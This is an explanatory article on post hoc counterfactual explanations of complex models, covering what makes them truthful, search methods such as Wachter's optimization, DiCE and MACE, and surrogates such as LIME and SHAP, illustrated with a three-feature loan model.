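# Post Hoc Counterfactual Explanations of Complex Models, and Whether They Can Be Truthful Without Tracing the Model

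## What does a post hoc counterfactual explanation claim, and what would make it true?

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision is a statement that the decision would have been different if certain facts about the case had been different. For example, when a bank's software turns down a loan, the bank may tell the applicant that £5,000 more income would have changed the decision. The explanation is post hoc if a separate procedure produces it after the decision, without changing the software that made the decision. Computer scientists have published many such procedures, mostly for models too complicated for a person to read. Whether the results are true explanations is disputed, because the procedures generally do not trace how the model calculated its decision.

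### A lender and two applicants

The model whose decision needs explaining, the target model, is in mathematical terms a function. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define a classifier as a function that maps every instance, meaning a complete list of feature values, to one of a finite set of classes. For a lender the features might be income and debt, and the classes "approve" and "refuse". The definition leaves out how a computer gets from the input to the class. One program may test a few conditions in turn and another may look the answer up in an enormous table; if they agree on every input, they compute the same function. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random fits less well, and one has to treat it as a function from inputs to probabilities.)

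Take a lender whose model uses three features: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and years in the current job. It approves an application if

income − debt ≥ 30, and (debt ≤ 20 or years in job ≥ 5).

Applicant A has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. Applicant B has an income of 45 and a debt of 24. Both have been in their jobs for two years, and the lender refuses both. The table shows the model's decisions on their real applications and on some altered ones.

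| Input | Income | Debt | Years in job | Income − debt | Debt ≤ 20 or years ≥ 5? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as submitted | 40 | 15 | 2 | 25 | yes | refuse |
| A with more income | 45 | 15 | 2 | 30 | yes | approve |
| A with less debt | 40 | 10 | 2 | 30 | yes | approve |
| A with longer in the job | 40 | 15 | 5 | 25 | yes | refuse |
| B, as submitted | 45 | 24 | 2 | 21 | no | refuse |
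| B with more income | 54 | 24 | 2 | 30 | no | refuse |
| B with less debt | 45 | 15 | 2 | 30 | yes | approve |

A misses only the first condition, by 5, so either £5,000 more income or £5,000 less debt would have brought approval. B fails both conditions. No rise in income alone would get B approved, because the debt would still be above 20 and two years in the job are too few. Cutting the debt to 15 would meet both conditions.

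### Where the idea came from

Philosophers studied counterfactual statements long before anyone applied them to software. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis proposed that "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true when, among the possible worlds where A holds, C holds in those most similar to the actual world. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argued that explaining an outcome means being able to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened if an intervention had changed one of its causes.

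In machine learning, David Martens and Foster Provost used the idea in 2013 to explain document classifiers. They looked for words whose removal from a web page would stop the classifier from labelling the page "adult". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, call this the closest earlier work in their field, but say the method does not extend easily to continuous quantities such as height or weight, or even to adding words.

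Wachter and colleagues' proposal covered automated decisions about people in general. They wanted explanations to help a person understand why a decision was made, give grounds for contesting it, and show what would have to change for a better result in future. Their standard example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. In general form, the explanation says that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had had certain other values. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so Lewis's closest world becomes the input at the shortest distance from the original. Two changes can be equally small, as with A's two remedies, which both come to £5,000. Wachter and colleagues accept that one decision can have several counterfactuals, and often recommend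 giving more than one.

Under this definition, the procedure changes the chosen inputs and keeps the others fixed, without any theory of how a person's circumstances are related. So "A would have got the loan with an income of 45" is a claim about the model, and the model's output on the input (45, 15, 2) makes it true. Whether A could find better-paid work, and whether changing jobs would reset A's years in the job to zero, are questions about recourse, the steps a person can take to get a different decision.

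The statement also concerns only one applicant. A counterfactual is valid if the target model gives the stated outcome when run on the altered input, and Amgoud and Cooper distinguish a weak and a strong form of this requirement. "Income 45" is weakly valid for A because the class changes when A's income goes from 40 to 45 and A's other values stay the same. Strong validity would require the lender to approve every possible applicant with an income of 45, but B has that income and is refused. Amgoud and Cooper classify nearly all existing methods as producing counterfactuals tied to a single case. If A repeats the statement to B as general advice, A will mislead B, even though the lender told A nothing false.

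### Models that nobody wrote

Anyone who can see the lender's rule can work all this out by arithmetic. The rule is an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow its calculation, so nobody needs a special procedure to explain it. People need such a procedure when the same pattern of decisions comes from a model they cannot read.

Large learned models are of that kind, even for the companies that build them. Engineers choose a structure and a training procedure, which then adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the training examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that "you're sort of growing it". Size adds to the difficulty. Wachter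 and colleagues (2017) compared networks of more than ten million parameters with the roughly seven items a person can hold in working memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that general-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters and spread information across many neurons, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour.

Researchers disagree about how opaque complex models are. Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued in 2026 that researchers have misread networks that are fairly orderly. One neuron in an early image-recognition model had looked like a jumble because it responded to both cars and cats, but Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, according to the news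 report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Even if Cammarata is right, a lender that deploys a large network today cannot give applicants a complete account of how the network works.

Post hoc methods avoid this obstacle in two ways. Some run the target model again on altered inputs and record its outputs. Others train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the target model's outputs, then use the surrogate to predict what the target model would do. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs in a stated region on which it agrees with the target model.

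### The step-by-step complaint

*AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2*, posted on Cardiff University's blog Open for Debate on 25 November 2024, summarizes the case against such methods in order to reject it. Many algorithms are so complex that no human being could follow every step, so "forensic" techniques instead predict how the algorithm would have decided on slightly different information. For example, they might predict whether a firm would have hired a candidate if her application had shown a strong grasp of Spanish. According to the argument, any technique that does not follow the algorithm step by step must rest on a massive simplification of it, and so cannot give a truthful picture of what explains the outcome.

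The name "post hoc" also invites suspicion, because it recalls both a well-known fallacy about causes and the habit of inventing respectable reasons afterwards. The post cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for the complaint, which is still current. Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026) quotes a journalist who repeats Rudin's view that explaining a black box is impossible by definition. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 1. Why (not)?* (2024) argues that explanations matter because they reveal hidden mistakes and prejudices and because people need them to plan their lives. It concludes that if complex algorithms cannot be explained, nobody should use them for high-stakes decisions.

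The objection that these explanations simplify the model applies much better to surrogates than to procedures that run the target model on an altered input. Such a procedure does not follow the model's steps, but the full model still computes the output, so the procedure does not simplify it. A surrogate for the lender that kept only the condition on income minus debt would wrongly predict approval for B at an income of 54.

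In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez reaches a similar conclusion through a more philosophical argument. Explanation in science is factive, meaning that both the explanation and the thing explained must be true. Otherwise, the phlogiston theory would count as explaining combustion. To reach a true explanation, researchers need access to the thing's inner workings or its full causal context, and an opaque model blocks that access. Páez therefore gives up on explanation in this traditional sense for such models and argues that people should instead seek understanding, which can tolerate some falsehood. The requirement of truth seems hard to dispute, but how much access it calls for depends on what the explanation asserts. Running the lender's model once is enough to establish that it approves the input (45, 15, 2).

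### Four things "truthful" can mean

On the plainest reading, a counterfactual explanation claims only that the altered input produces the stated decision. This is validity again, and anyone who can run the target model can check it. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) call a tool "inherently faithful" only if its central claim can be judged true or false by running the target model directly. In their system, tools that rely on a proxy can be used to suggest claims but not to confirm them. By this standard, "A would have got the loan with an income of 45" is true and "B would have got it with 54" is false. Validity is also the only generally accepted test. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for a single measure of counterfactuals beyond checking validity.

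A valid statement can still give credit to a feature that had no effect. Suppose the lender tells A that an income of 45 and five years in the job would have led to approval. The model does approve that input, but the extra years have no effect because A's debt already satisfies the second condition. A stricter meaning of "truthful" therefore requires the named feature to be a difference-maker, which means that changing it, with stated other things held fixed, changes the decision. Whether a feature is a difference-maker can depend on the values at which those other things are held. Moving B from two years in the job to five changes nothing at B's actual income of 45, but turns a refusal into an approval at an income of 54.

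An explainer can also tell the truth about a difference-maker and still leave the listener with a false belief. If the lender mentions only income to A, A may suppose that the debt was not a problem and spend a year trying to get a pay rise, when paying off £5,000 would also have worked. Running the model cannot show whether an explanation is truthful in this sense, because that depends on which facts the explainer selects and what the recipient will infer from them. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that a single counterfactual may point to a fact the person cannot change, even when there is another they could. They propose supplying several varied counterfactuals.

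The step-by-step complaint relies on the remaining meaning, that the account matches the internal process. Researchers often use "faithful" this way. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's true reasoning and is more than a plausible account. A step-by-step trace of the computation from input to output would meet this standard, but a counterfactual on its own cannot. The program that tests conditions and the program that consults a table both approve A at 45, and nobody could tell from a list of such results, however long, which one is running. The counterfactual is not false about the process, because it makes no claim about it. It misrepresents the process only when someone offers it, or takes it, as a description of that process.

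In much of their argument, critics and defenders switch between these meanings. Critics start from the model's internal process and conclude that the explanations "cannot be truthful", which a refused applicant would naturally take to mean that the advice about income is unreliable. The Cardiff University reply makes the opposite switch by counting an explanation as truthful if the details it omits do not affect which change of input it picks out. That standard is reasonable for outputs and difference-makers, but it does not answer a critic who wanted an account of the process. The 2017 proposal is also ambiguous, because one of its aims is to help people understand why a decision was reached, yet its definition expressly leaves out the internal logic.

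More technical vocabulary has not solved this problem. In a study of language models answering clinical questions, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes valid counterfactuals from faithful explanations, because a model may do well on one and badly on the other, and warns against combining them into one score. "Faithfulness" itself covers several requirements. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that standard measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures apply to explanations that identify some features as important. Sufficiency measures whether the model's score holds up when only those features remain, and comprehensiveness measures whether it falls when they are removed.

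The two measures can give different results. An applicant with a debt of 15 and six years in the job meets the lender's second condition in two ways, either of which is enough. An explanation that names only the low debt does well on sufficiency, because the low debt is enough by itself, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the six years would be enough without it. Shanklin and colleagues study feature scores and selected features, and suggest that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals. They argue that the general demand for accuracy is incomplete, not that one measure is right and the others mistaken. In their view, whoever evaluates an explanation still has to decide what it claims, which altered inputs to test it on and how to combine the test results into one score, and has to justify those choices by how people will use the explanation.

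## How are counterfactuals found by testing the model itself?

Simple arithmetic was enough to find applicant A's remedies because the lender's rule has two conditions and three features. Arithmetic doesn't work for a model that nobody can read, and trying every possible application is impractical, since twenty features with ten values each give 10²⁰ combinations. A computer program therefore has to search for counterfactuals. It usually proposes an altered input, runs the target model on it, and uses the result to choose the next proposal, until the model gives the wanted output and the alteration is small.

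### The search as an optimization

Where training adjusts a network's weights (its numerical parameters) to fit the examples, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. For an original input x and a target output y′, they look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the target model's output on the altered input. The squared term measures how far that output is from the target output, and is zero when they match. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the input has changed. The weight λ sets how much missing the target output counts relative to changing the input. Taking the maximum over λ rules out any miss, because λ could otherwise grow without limit. In practice, the program solves for x′ with one value of λ, then raises λ and solves again until the model's output is close enough to the target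 output.

Suppose the lender's model also gives a score, income minus debt, and that A has a score of 25 but needs 30. (A's low debt already satisfies the second condition.) Let the distance be the sum of the absolute changes, in thousands of pounds. If the program raises A's income by t, the objective is λ(5 − t)² + t, which is smallest at t = 5 − 1/(2λ). The program proposes a rise of 4.5 with λ = 1, 4.95 with λ = 10, and 4.995 with λ = 100. None of these would get A the loan. The proposed rise gets closer to 5 as λ grows but stays below it, so somebody has to round it up and run the model on the final figure.

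*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) reports that many implementations fix λ in advance rather than raising it. They do so partly because requiring the exact target may leave no solution. With a fixed λ, the target is only a preference, so the counterfactual can fall well short of it.

A network's output varies smoothly with its input, so the program can use the same calculus as in training to find the direction in which the output rises fastest. This doesn't work if the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", because those outputs have no slope. Even with a slope, the search can settle in a local minimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result, with the others as possible alternatives.

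### The distance function chooses the explanation

With absolute changes, A's two remedies are both at a distance of 5, and so is any mixture of them. If the program instead squares the changes before adding them, changing income alone gives a distance of 25, while raising income by 2.5 and cutting debt by 2.5 gives 12.5. The lender would then tell A to aim for an income of 42.5 and a debt of 12.5, although neither the model nor A's application has changed.

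Wachter and colleagues found the same effect on real data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each, 941 weights in total, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and law-school entrance exam score. They then searched for the changes that would make the network predict an average result. With a plain squared distance, the search gave students race values of 0.3 or −1.0, although the data codes white as 0 and black as 1. They fixed this by running the search twice, with race set to 0 and then to 1, and keeping the closer answer. The search then produced absurd grade averages. The table shows two white students, one predicted to do better than average and one worse.

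| Distance function | Student with grade average 3.7, exam 48.0 | Student with grade average 2.7, exam 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | grades −1.6, exam 45.9 | grades 8.4, exam 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | grades 3.5, exam 33.1 | grades 2.9, exam 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | grades 3.7, exam 32.4 | grades 2.7, exam 34.9 |

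Grade averages span a few points and exam scores span dozens, so an unscaled distance makes a large change in grades look small. Scaling by the standard deviation, a measure of how much each feature varies among students, shifted nearly all the change to the exam score. The last row uses the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice. It adds up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical deviation from its median. Minimizing a sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, and here the grades did not change.

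"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" uses the recommended distance again on a network that predicts diabetes risk from eight features of women of Pima heritage, keeping every feature within the range seen in the training data. Most answers changed one or two features. One woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3, and another would have had that score with particular levels of both glucose and insulin. Such short answers are easy to read, but they are short because of the distance function, so they do not show that the network relies on only one or two features.

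Kinjo expresses this dependence mathematically. The x′ that minimizes the objective is also the most probable x′ under a distribution that combines the target with a prior, an assumption about which changes are likely. The prior is proportional to exp(−d(x, x′)), so squared distances correspond to a normal distribution and absolute distances to a Laplace distribution. The target model doesn't determine this prior, so the person who designs the search has to supply it.

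In the law-school results, the recommended distance gave both black students in the sample counterfactuals that changed race to white and raised the exam score. A change that doesn't affect the prediction only increases the distance, so a truly closest counterfactual contains no such changes. Wachter and colleagues therefore infer that the network treated these students differently because of their race. They warn that race may still have mattered to the white students' predictions, even though their counterfactuals, from the same network, left race unchanged.

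### Several answers at once

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, which searches for a set of counterfactuals together. Its objective adds the average gap between the model's output and the desired output to the average distance from the original, then subtracts a reward for diversity. The reward is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + D), where D is the distance between two members of the set. For a set of two, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if the counterfactuals are identical and about 0.94 if they are at a distance of 3.

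DiCE starts from random inputs and improves them by gradient descent for at most 5,000 steps. Wachter and colleagues penalize the squared distance between the model's output and its target. With a target at the far end of the output's scale, that penalty demands larger changes than the person needs, so DiCE stops penalizing an answer once its output is safely past the threshold. It then restores slightly changed numerical features to their original values one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped. This removes some of the unnecessary changes left by an imperfect search.

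On four datasets about income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's answers were valid, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten at a time. A simpler method with random restarts produced more duplicates and failures as the number requested rose. DiCE's answers were more diverse, but this put them further from the original input. Some were also useless as advice. In one bail case, the suggested changes included being white and being charged with a misdemeanour instead of a felony. Mothilal and colleagues point out that such an answer can still alert the model's builders to a possible racial bias.

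DiCE remains a standard comparison for newer methods, for example in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026). However, Mothilal and colleagues say that its search may fail to reach the target because the objective has many local minima. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that all of DiCE's outputs were valid on two credit datasets, but on hospital triage data the average share of valid outputs fell from 99% to 68% across five settings.

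Gradient descent also needs a smooth model, which rules out decision trees. Other heuristics need only the model's outputs. *CFNOW*, described in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), first finds any input that flips the decision, however far it is from the original, and then refines it. It does not guarantee that the first such input is the best one.

### Exact search

When a heuristic search finds nothing, the applicant cannot tell whether no remedy exists or the search missed one. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) removed this doubt for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The paper's program first lists the permitted changes to each feature and how difficult each change is. For example, age may be fixed, a doctorate may be gained but not lost, and the number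 of credit cards must be a whole number. The program then sets up an integer program, an optimization problem whose yes-or-no unknowns select at most one change per feature. The selected changes must together flip the decision.

A standard solver either finds the easiest combination of changes that works or proves that no permitted combination does. In the experiments by Ustun and colleagues, this took less than a tenth of a second. Repeating the search can produce a list of options for a refused applicant. In their example, a person could cut their credit cards from five to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account.

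In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called MACE, which extended exact search to decision trees, forests and small neural networks.

1. Translate the target model into a logical formula that is true of an input and an output exactly when the model gives that output for that input.
2. Translate "the altered input is within distance δ of the original" into another formula, with distances scaled to run from 0 to 1.
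3. Ask a solver whether any input satisfies both formulas and gets the other decision. The solver either produces such an input or proves that there is none.
4. If there is one, halve the distance and ask again. If there is none, try a larger distance. Continue until the gap between the two is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

Ten such questions locate the nearest counterfactual to within a thousandth of the scale, with a certificate that no counterfactual lies closer than the last distance the solver ruled out. MACE found a counterfactual for every case tested. On average, its counterfactuals were closer than those of earlier methods by 70.2% on an income dataset, 75.4% on a credit dataset and 21.1% on bail data.

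MACE's formula for a neural network contains a clause for every hidden unit, so it takes account of each step in the network's calculation. This improves the guarantee about distance, but MACE still outputs a counterfactual, which doesn't describe those steps.

The choice of distance is no less important when the search is exact. Karimi and colleagues took 500 people whom a forest of decision trees had classified unfavourably and computed counterfactuals that were as good as the nearest possible under each of three definitions of distance. The share that changed the person's age was 13.2% when distance meant the number of features changed, 20.4% when it meant the average change, and 84.4% when it meant the largest single change. Under the last definition, extra changes add nothing to the distance as long as none exceeds the largest, which probably explains part of the jump. Many of the age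 changes made people younger.

### Why "closest" is expensive

Karimi and colleagues used MACE to explain networks with two hidden layers of ten units, and they say its running time depends directly on the solver. *NICE* (2021), which introduces a faster heuristic, left MACE out of its comparisons partly because the solver was slow and partly because of how MACE's code encodes categories.

Better software may help, but it has limits. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results on how computing time grows with the size of the problem. In the best case the time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Many versions of the problem are NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no algorithm finds answers quickly in every case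 unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult.

| Target model | Finding the closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| One linear classifier | polynomial time |
| One decision tree, or a decision diagram whose branches may rejoin | polynomial time |
| Monotonic model, in which raising a feature never pushes the decision both ways | polynomial time |
| Nearest-neighbour model, which copies the decisions on the most similar known cases | polynomial time for straight-line distance on continuous features; NP-complete for summed absolute changes or yes-or-no features |
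| Neural network with standard (ReLU) units | NP-complete |
| Ensemble that combines several linear classifiers, decision diagrams or networks | NP-complete |
| Sum or average of many decision trees | NP-hard |

The three-feature lender falls in the easy part of the table, because more income, less debt and more years in the job never hurt an applicant. Large networks and forests of trees, the models that most need post hoc explanation, fall in the hard part. Even a linear classifier becomes hard to explain if a second network must also classify the counterfactual as plausible.

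Even a nearly optimal counterfactual can be hard to find. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for models with yes-or-no features can guarantee a value of the Wachter objective within even an exponentially large factor of the best. This holds for networks with a single hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models.

These results concern the worst case, so a heuristic may still do well on the cases lenders see. Most of the results also assume yes-or-no features, and little is known about continuous ones such as income. Artelt and colleagues conclude that researchers might do better to seek a counterfactual with reasonable properties than the best one. That seems sensible for giving advice, but not for claiming that an applicant needed at least a certain sum.

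Counterfactuals can be hard to check as well as to find. Amgoud and Cooper show that when a classifier is expressed as a logical formula, it is already difficult to decide whether a given statement qualifies as any of several kinds of counterfactual. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that it qualifies, but confirming the claim means ruling out every possible counterexample. The claim that A would have got the loan with an income of 45 is much easier to check, because it concerns a single input.

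### Keeping the answer among realistic cases

The closest input that flips a decision may not match any real person. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) give the example of a life-insurance system that advises an applicant with a severe disability to do more sport. They add that models tend to be less reliable where training data are sparse, so a loan applicant whose details change to match an input there may get the loan and then default.

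Their method, also called FACE, turns the training data into a graph. Each known case is a point, and the program links points that are close together. It gives a link a low weight if the link is short and runs through a region with many cases, and a high weight if the region is nearly empty. The user can delete links that require impossible changes, such as growing younger, and can set minimums for the model's confidence and for the density of data around the destination. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight from the applicant to a case that meets these minimums.

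The counterfactual FACE finds is a real case from the data, and so is every step on the path to it. In a test on handwritten digits, FACE turned a zero into an eight through a series of intermediate zeros from the dataset. Whether it finds a good counterfactual depends on its settings, however. On artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues found that FACE returned nothing under strict settings, a good counterfactual when they relaxed the settings, and a bad one when they relaxed them further. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) presents a follow-up method that scores a path by how improbable the cases along it are. A probable path is evidence that similar people exist at each stage, but such data alone cannot show whether any one person can move from one stage to the next, because that is a causal question.

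Images need another approach, because people do not see a picture as a list of pixel values. One approach uses a generative model, a network trained to compress examples into short codes and rebuild realistic examples from them. The program encodes the original input, changes the code slightly, rebuilds an input from it and runs the target model on the result, repeating these steps until the decision flips. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes C-CHVAE, a version for data about people that can keep protected features fixed. These methods measure distance between codes, so which counterfactual is closest depends on the generative model. Whether a rebuilt input is a valid counterfactual still depends only on the target model's output.

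### The same search as an attack

Security researchers had been running almost the same search for a different purpose. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, often an image whose changes people can barely see. DeepFool, a well-known attack, looks for the smallest change that alters a model's classification. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name."

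Pawelczyk and colleagues made the connection precise for models that are roughly linear near the input. If w is the list of weights and the score is m below the threshold, the smallest change that reaches the threshold, measured by straight-line distance, is (m/‖w‖²)w. For A, the shortfall is 5 and the weights are 1 for income and −1 for debt, so the change raises income by 2.5 and cuts debt by 2.5. The squared distance gave the same answer earlier. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, Wachter and colleagues' search, DeepFool and another standard attack all reach the same point. The generative method C-CHVAE has the same objective as an attack that uses a generative model, if both use the same generative model and no features are protected.

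Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what the altered features mean to people. A understands the word "income", but a faint pattern across thousands of pixels has no name. Wachter and colleagues add that adversarial images seem to lie just outside the range of real images, and they doubt that counterfactuals can reliably explain images until researchers can describe that range better.

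An adversarial result is a true counterfactual about the model. If adding a faint pattern to an image of a cat makes a network classify it as a lorry, then the network would have output "lorry" for the altered image, and engineers have good reason to want to know this. But we can't infer from this result how the network classifies other cats and lorries.

The same thing can happen with tabular data. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model correctly assigns to the same class, without crossing into another class. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket where the model gives the wanted decision but which contains no correctly classified training example. Such pockets arise because a model must give an output for every input, even in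 regions where it had no training data.

Laugel and colleagues look for pockets around an input by drawing a ball that reaches to the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. They fill the ball with random points, run the model on them and group neighbouring points that the model assigns to the other class. If a group does not connect to a training example, they widen the area and try again. In one illustration, a forest of three decision trees was right on 98% of new cases, yet the test found a square pocket of one class inside the other's region, containing no training example of the pocket's class. Across several datasets, they judged the risk of unjustified counterfactuals to be high, and most of the methods they examined did not distinguish these from justified ones.

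Laugel and colleagues argue that a physician would find an explanation useless, or even dangerous, if it was not based on actual medical cases. This is a strong reason not to act on an unjustified counterfactual, but it doesn't make the counterfactual untrue, since the model does give that output for that input. Filtering out unjustified counterfactuals also requires the training data or a substitute, which an outside auditor may not have.

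### What one run of the model settles

Mothilal and colleagues say that counterfactuals are "always truthful" about the underlying model because they report its direct outputs, unlike explanations from simplified stand-ins such as those LIME fits. The hospital results show that this is true only under a condition. A search can change an input after testing it. DiCE, for example, treats categories such as occupation as continuous numbers while it searches and converts them to real categories at the end, so the input it shows a person can differ from the one it was improving. Counterfactuals are therefore guaranteed to be truthful only if the target model is run once more on the final input, exactly as the applicant will read it, and any candidate that fails is discarded.

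After that check, the truth of the statement about the output does not depend on whether the program found the input with gradients, a solver, a generative model or a guess. It does not depend on a simplified model either. A lender can run the check without knowing what any part of the network does, provided it uses the same version of the model that produced the refusal.

Claims about the smallest change need more evidence. If the lender knows that extra income never counts against anyone, an approval at £45,000 and a refusal at £44,999 show that A needed an income of at least £45,000, with everything else unchanged. Without that knowledge, a few runs can't rule out that approvals begin at £43,000, stop at £44,000 and begin again at £45,000. A lender that used a heuristic search on a large network can therefore truthfully tell A that £5,000 more would have been enough, but it needs a proof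 to say that nothing less would have been.

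## How does a simplified model predict what the original would have decided?

Each run of the lender's model shows the decision only for the input tested. After testing an income of 45, A would need a separate run for an income of 44, for an income of 60, and for each change in debt. A surrogate replaces those runs with predictions of what the lender's model would decide, and these may be wrong.

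### LIME fits a line around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known surrogate method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?* They reasoned that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. LIME explains how a classifier labelled a document as follows.

1. Describe the document by features that people understand, such as which words it contains, even if the classifier uses something more obscure.
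2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. Run the target model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Choose a small number of words, K, and fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, so that the copies with the largest weights count most.
6. Report the coefficient of each chosen word.

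In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The target model's output on a copy is f(z), and z′ represents the same copy as a list of ones for the words present and zeros for the words absent. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is 5, a copy at a distance of 5 has a weight of about 0.37, and one at a distance of 10 about 0.02. The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, so LIME looks for the best-fitting linear model that is short enough to read. It uses an approximation because finding the exact best takes too long.

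The lender's features are amounts, so the altered copies would have different amounts instead of missing words. Suppose the program fits the lender's score, income minus debt. It finds a coefficient of 1 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for years in the job. Applying the threshold to this fitted score gives a surrogate for the decision, which approves if income − debt ≥ 30.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that such summaries can expose a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. Then they showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the image patches LIME had picked out, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

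Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of their method. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why. If the model's output curves sharply even near the case being explained, no linear model will fit it well.

### SHAP divides up a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method called SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the model's average output over some reference population. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one moves the expected output. The size of each step can depend on the order, so a feature's score is its average step over all possible orders. The scores add up exactly to the output being explained:

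f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M,

where φ₀ is the average output and φ₁ to φ_M are the scores of the M features. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its coefficient times the gap between the applicant's value and the average value.

Suppose past applicants had an average income of 50 and an average debt of 20, so the lender's average score was 30. A's income of 40 contributes −10 because it is 10 below average. A's debt of 15 contributes +5 because it is 5 below average and debt lowers the score. A's score is therefore 30 − 10 + 5 = 25. Paying off £5,000 of the debt would have brought approval, although A might take the +5 to mean that the debt was not an obstacle.

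The scores also depend on the comparison group. If past applicants had an average income of 35 and an average debt of 10, their average score would be 25. A's income would then get +5 and A's debt −5. Both signs have flipped, although the model and the application are the same.

Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP's scores are the only ones of this additive form that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much with every combination of the other features. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof applies only after someone has decided how to calculate the output when some features are unknown, and that this decision matters. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME has the same additive form, and that a particular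 weighting of the altered copies makes its regression return SHAP's scores.

### Rules and trees

Other surrogates take the form of rules. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes the output of Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, as a single decision rule stating the conditions behind the decision. The rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same decision as the original input, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet them. Anchors looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision. For B, "refuse if debt is above 20 and time in the job is under five years" would be an anchor with a precision of 100%. It implies that B cannot get the loan by earning more.

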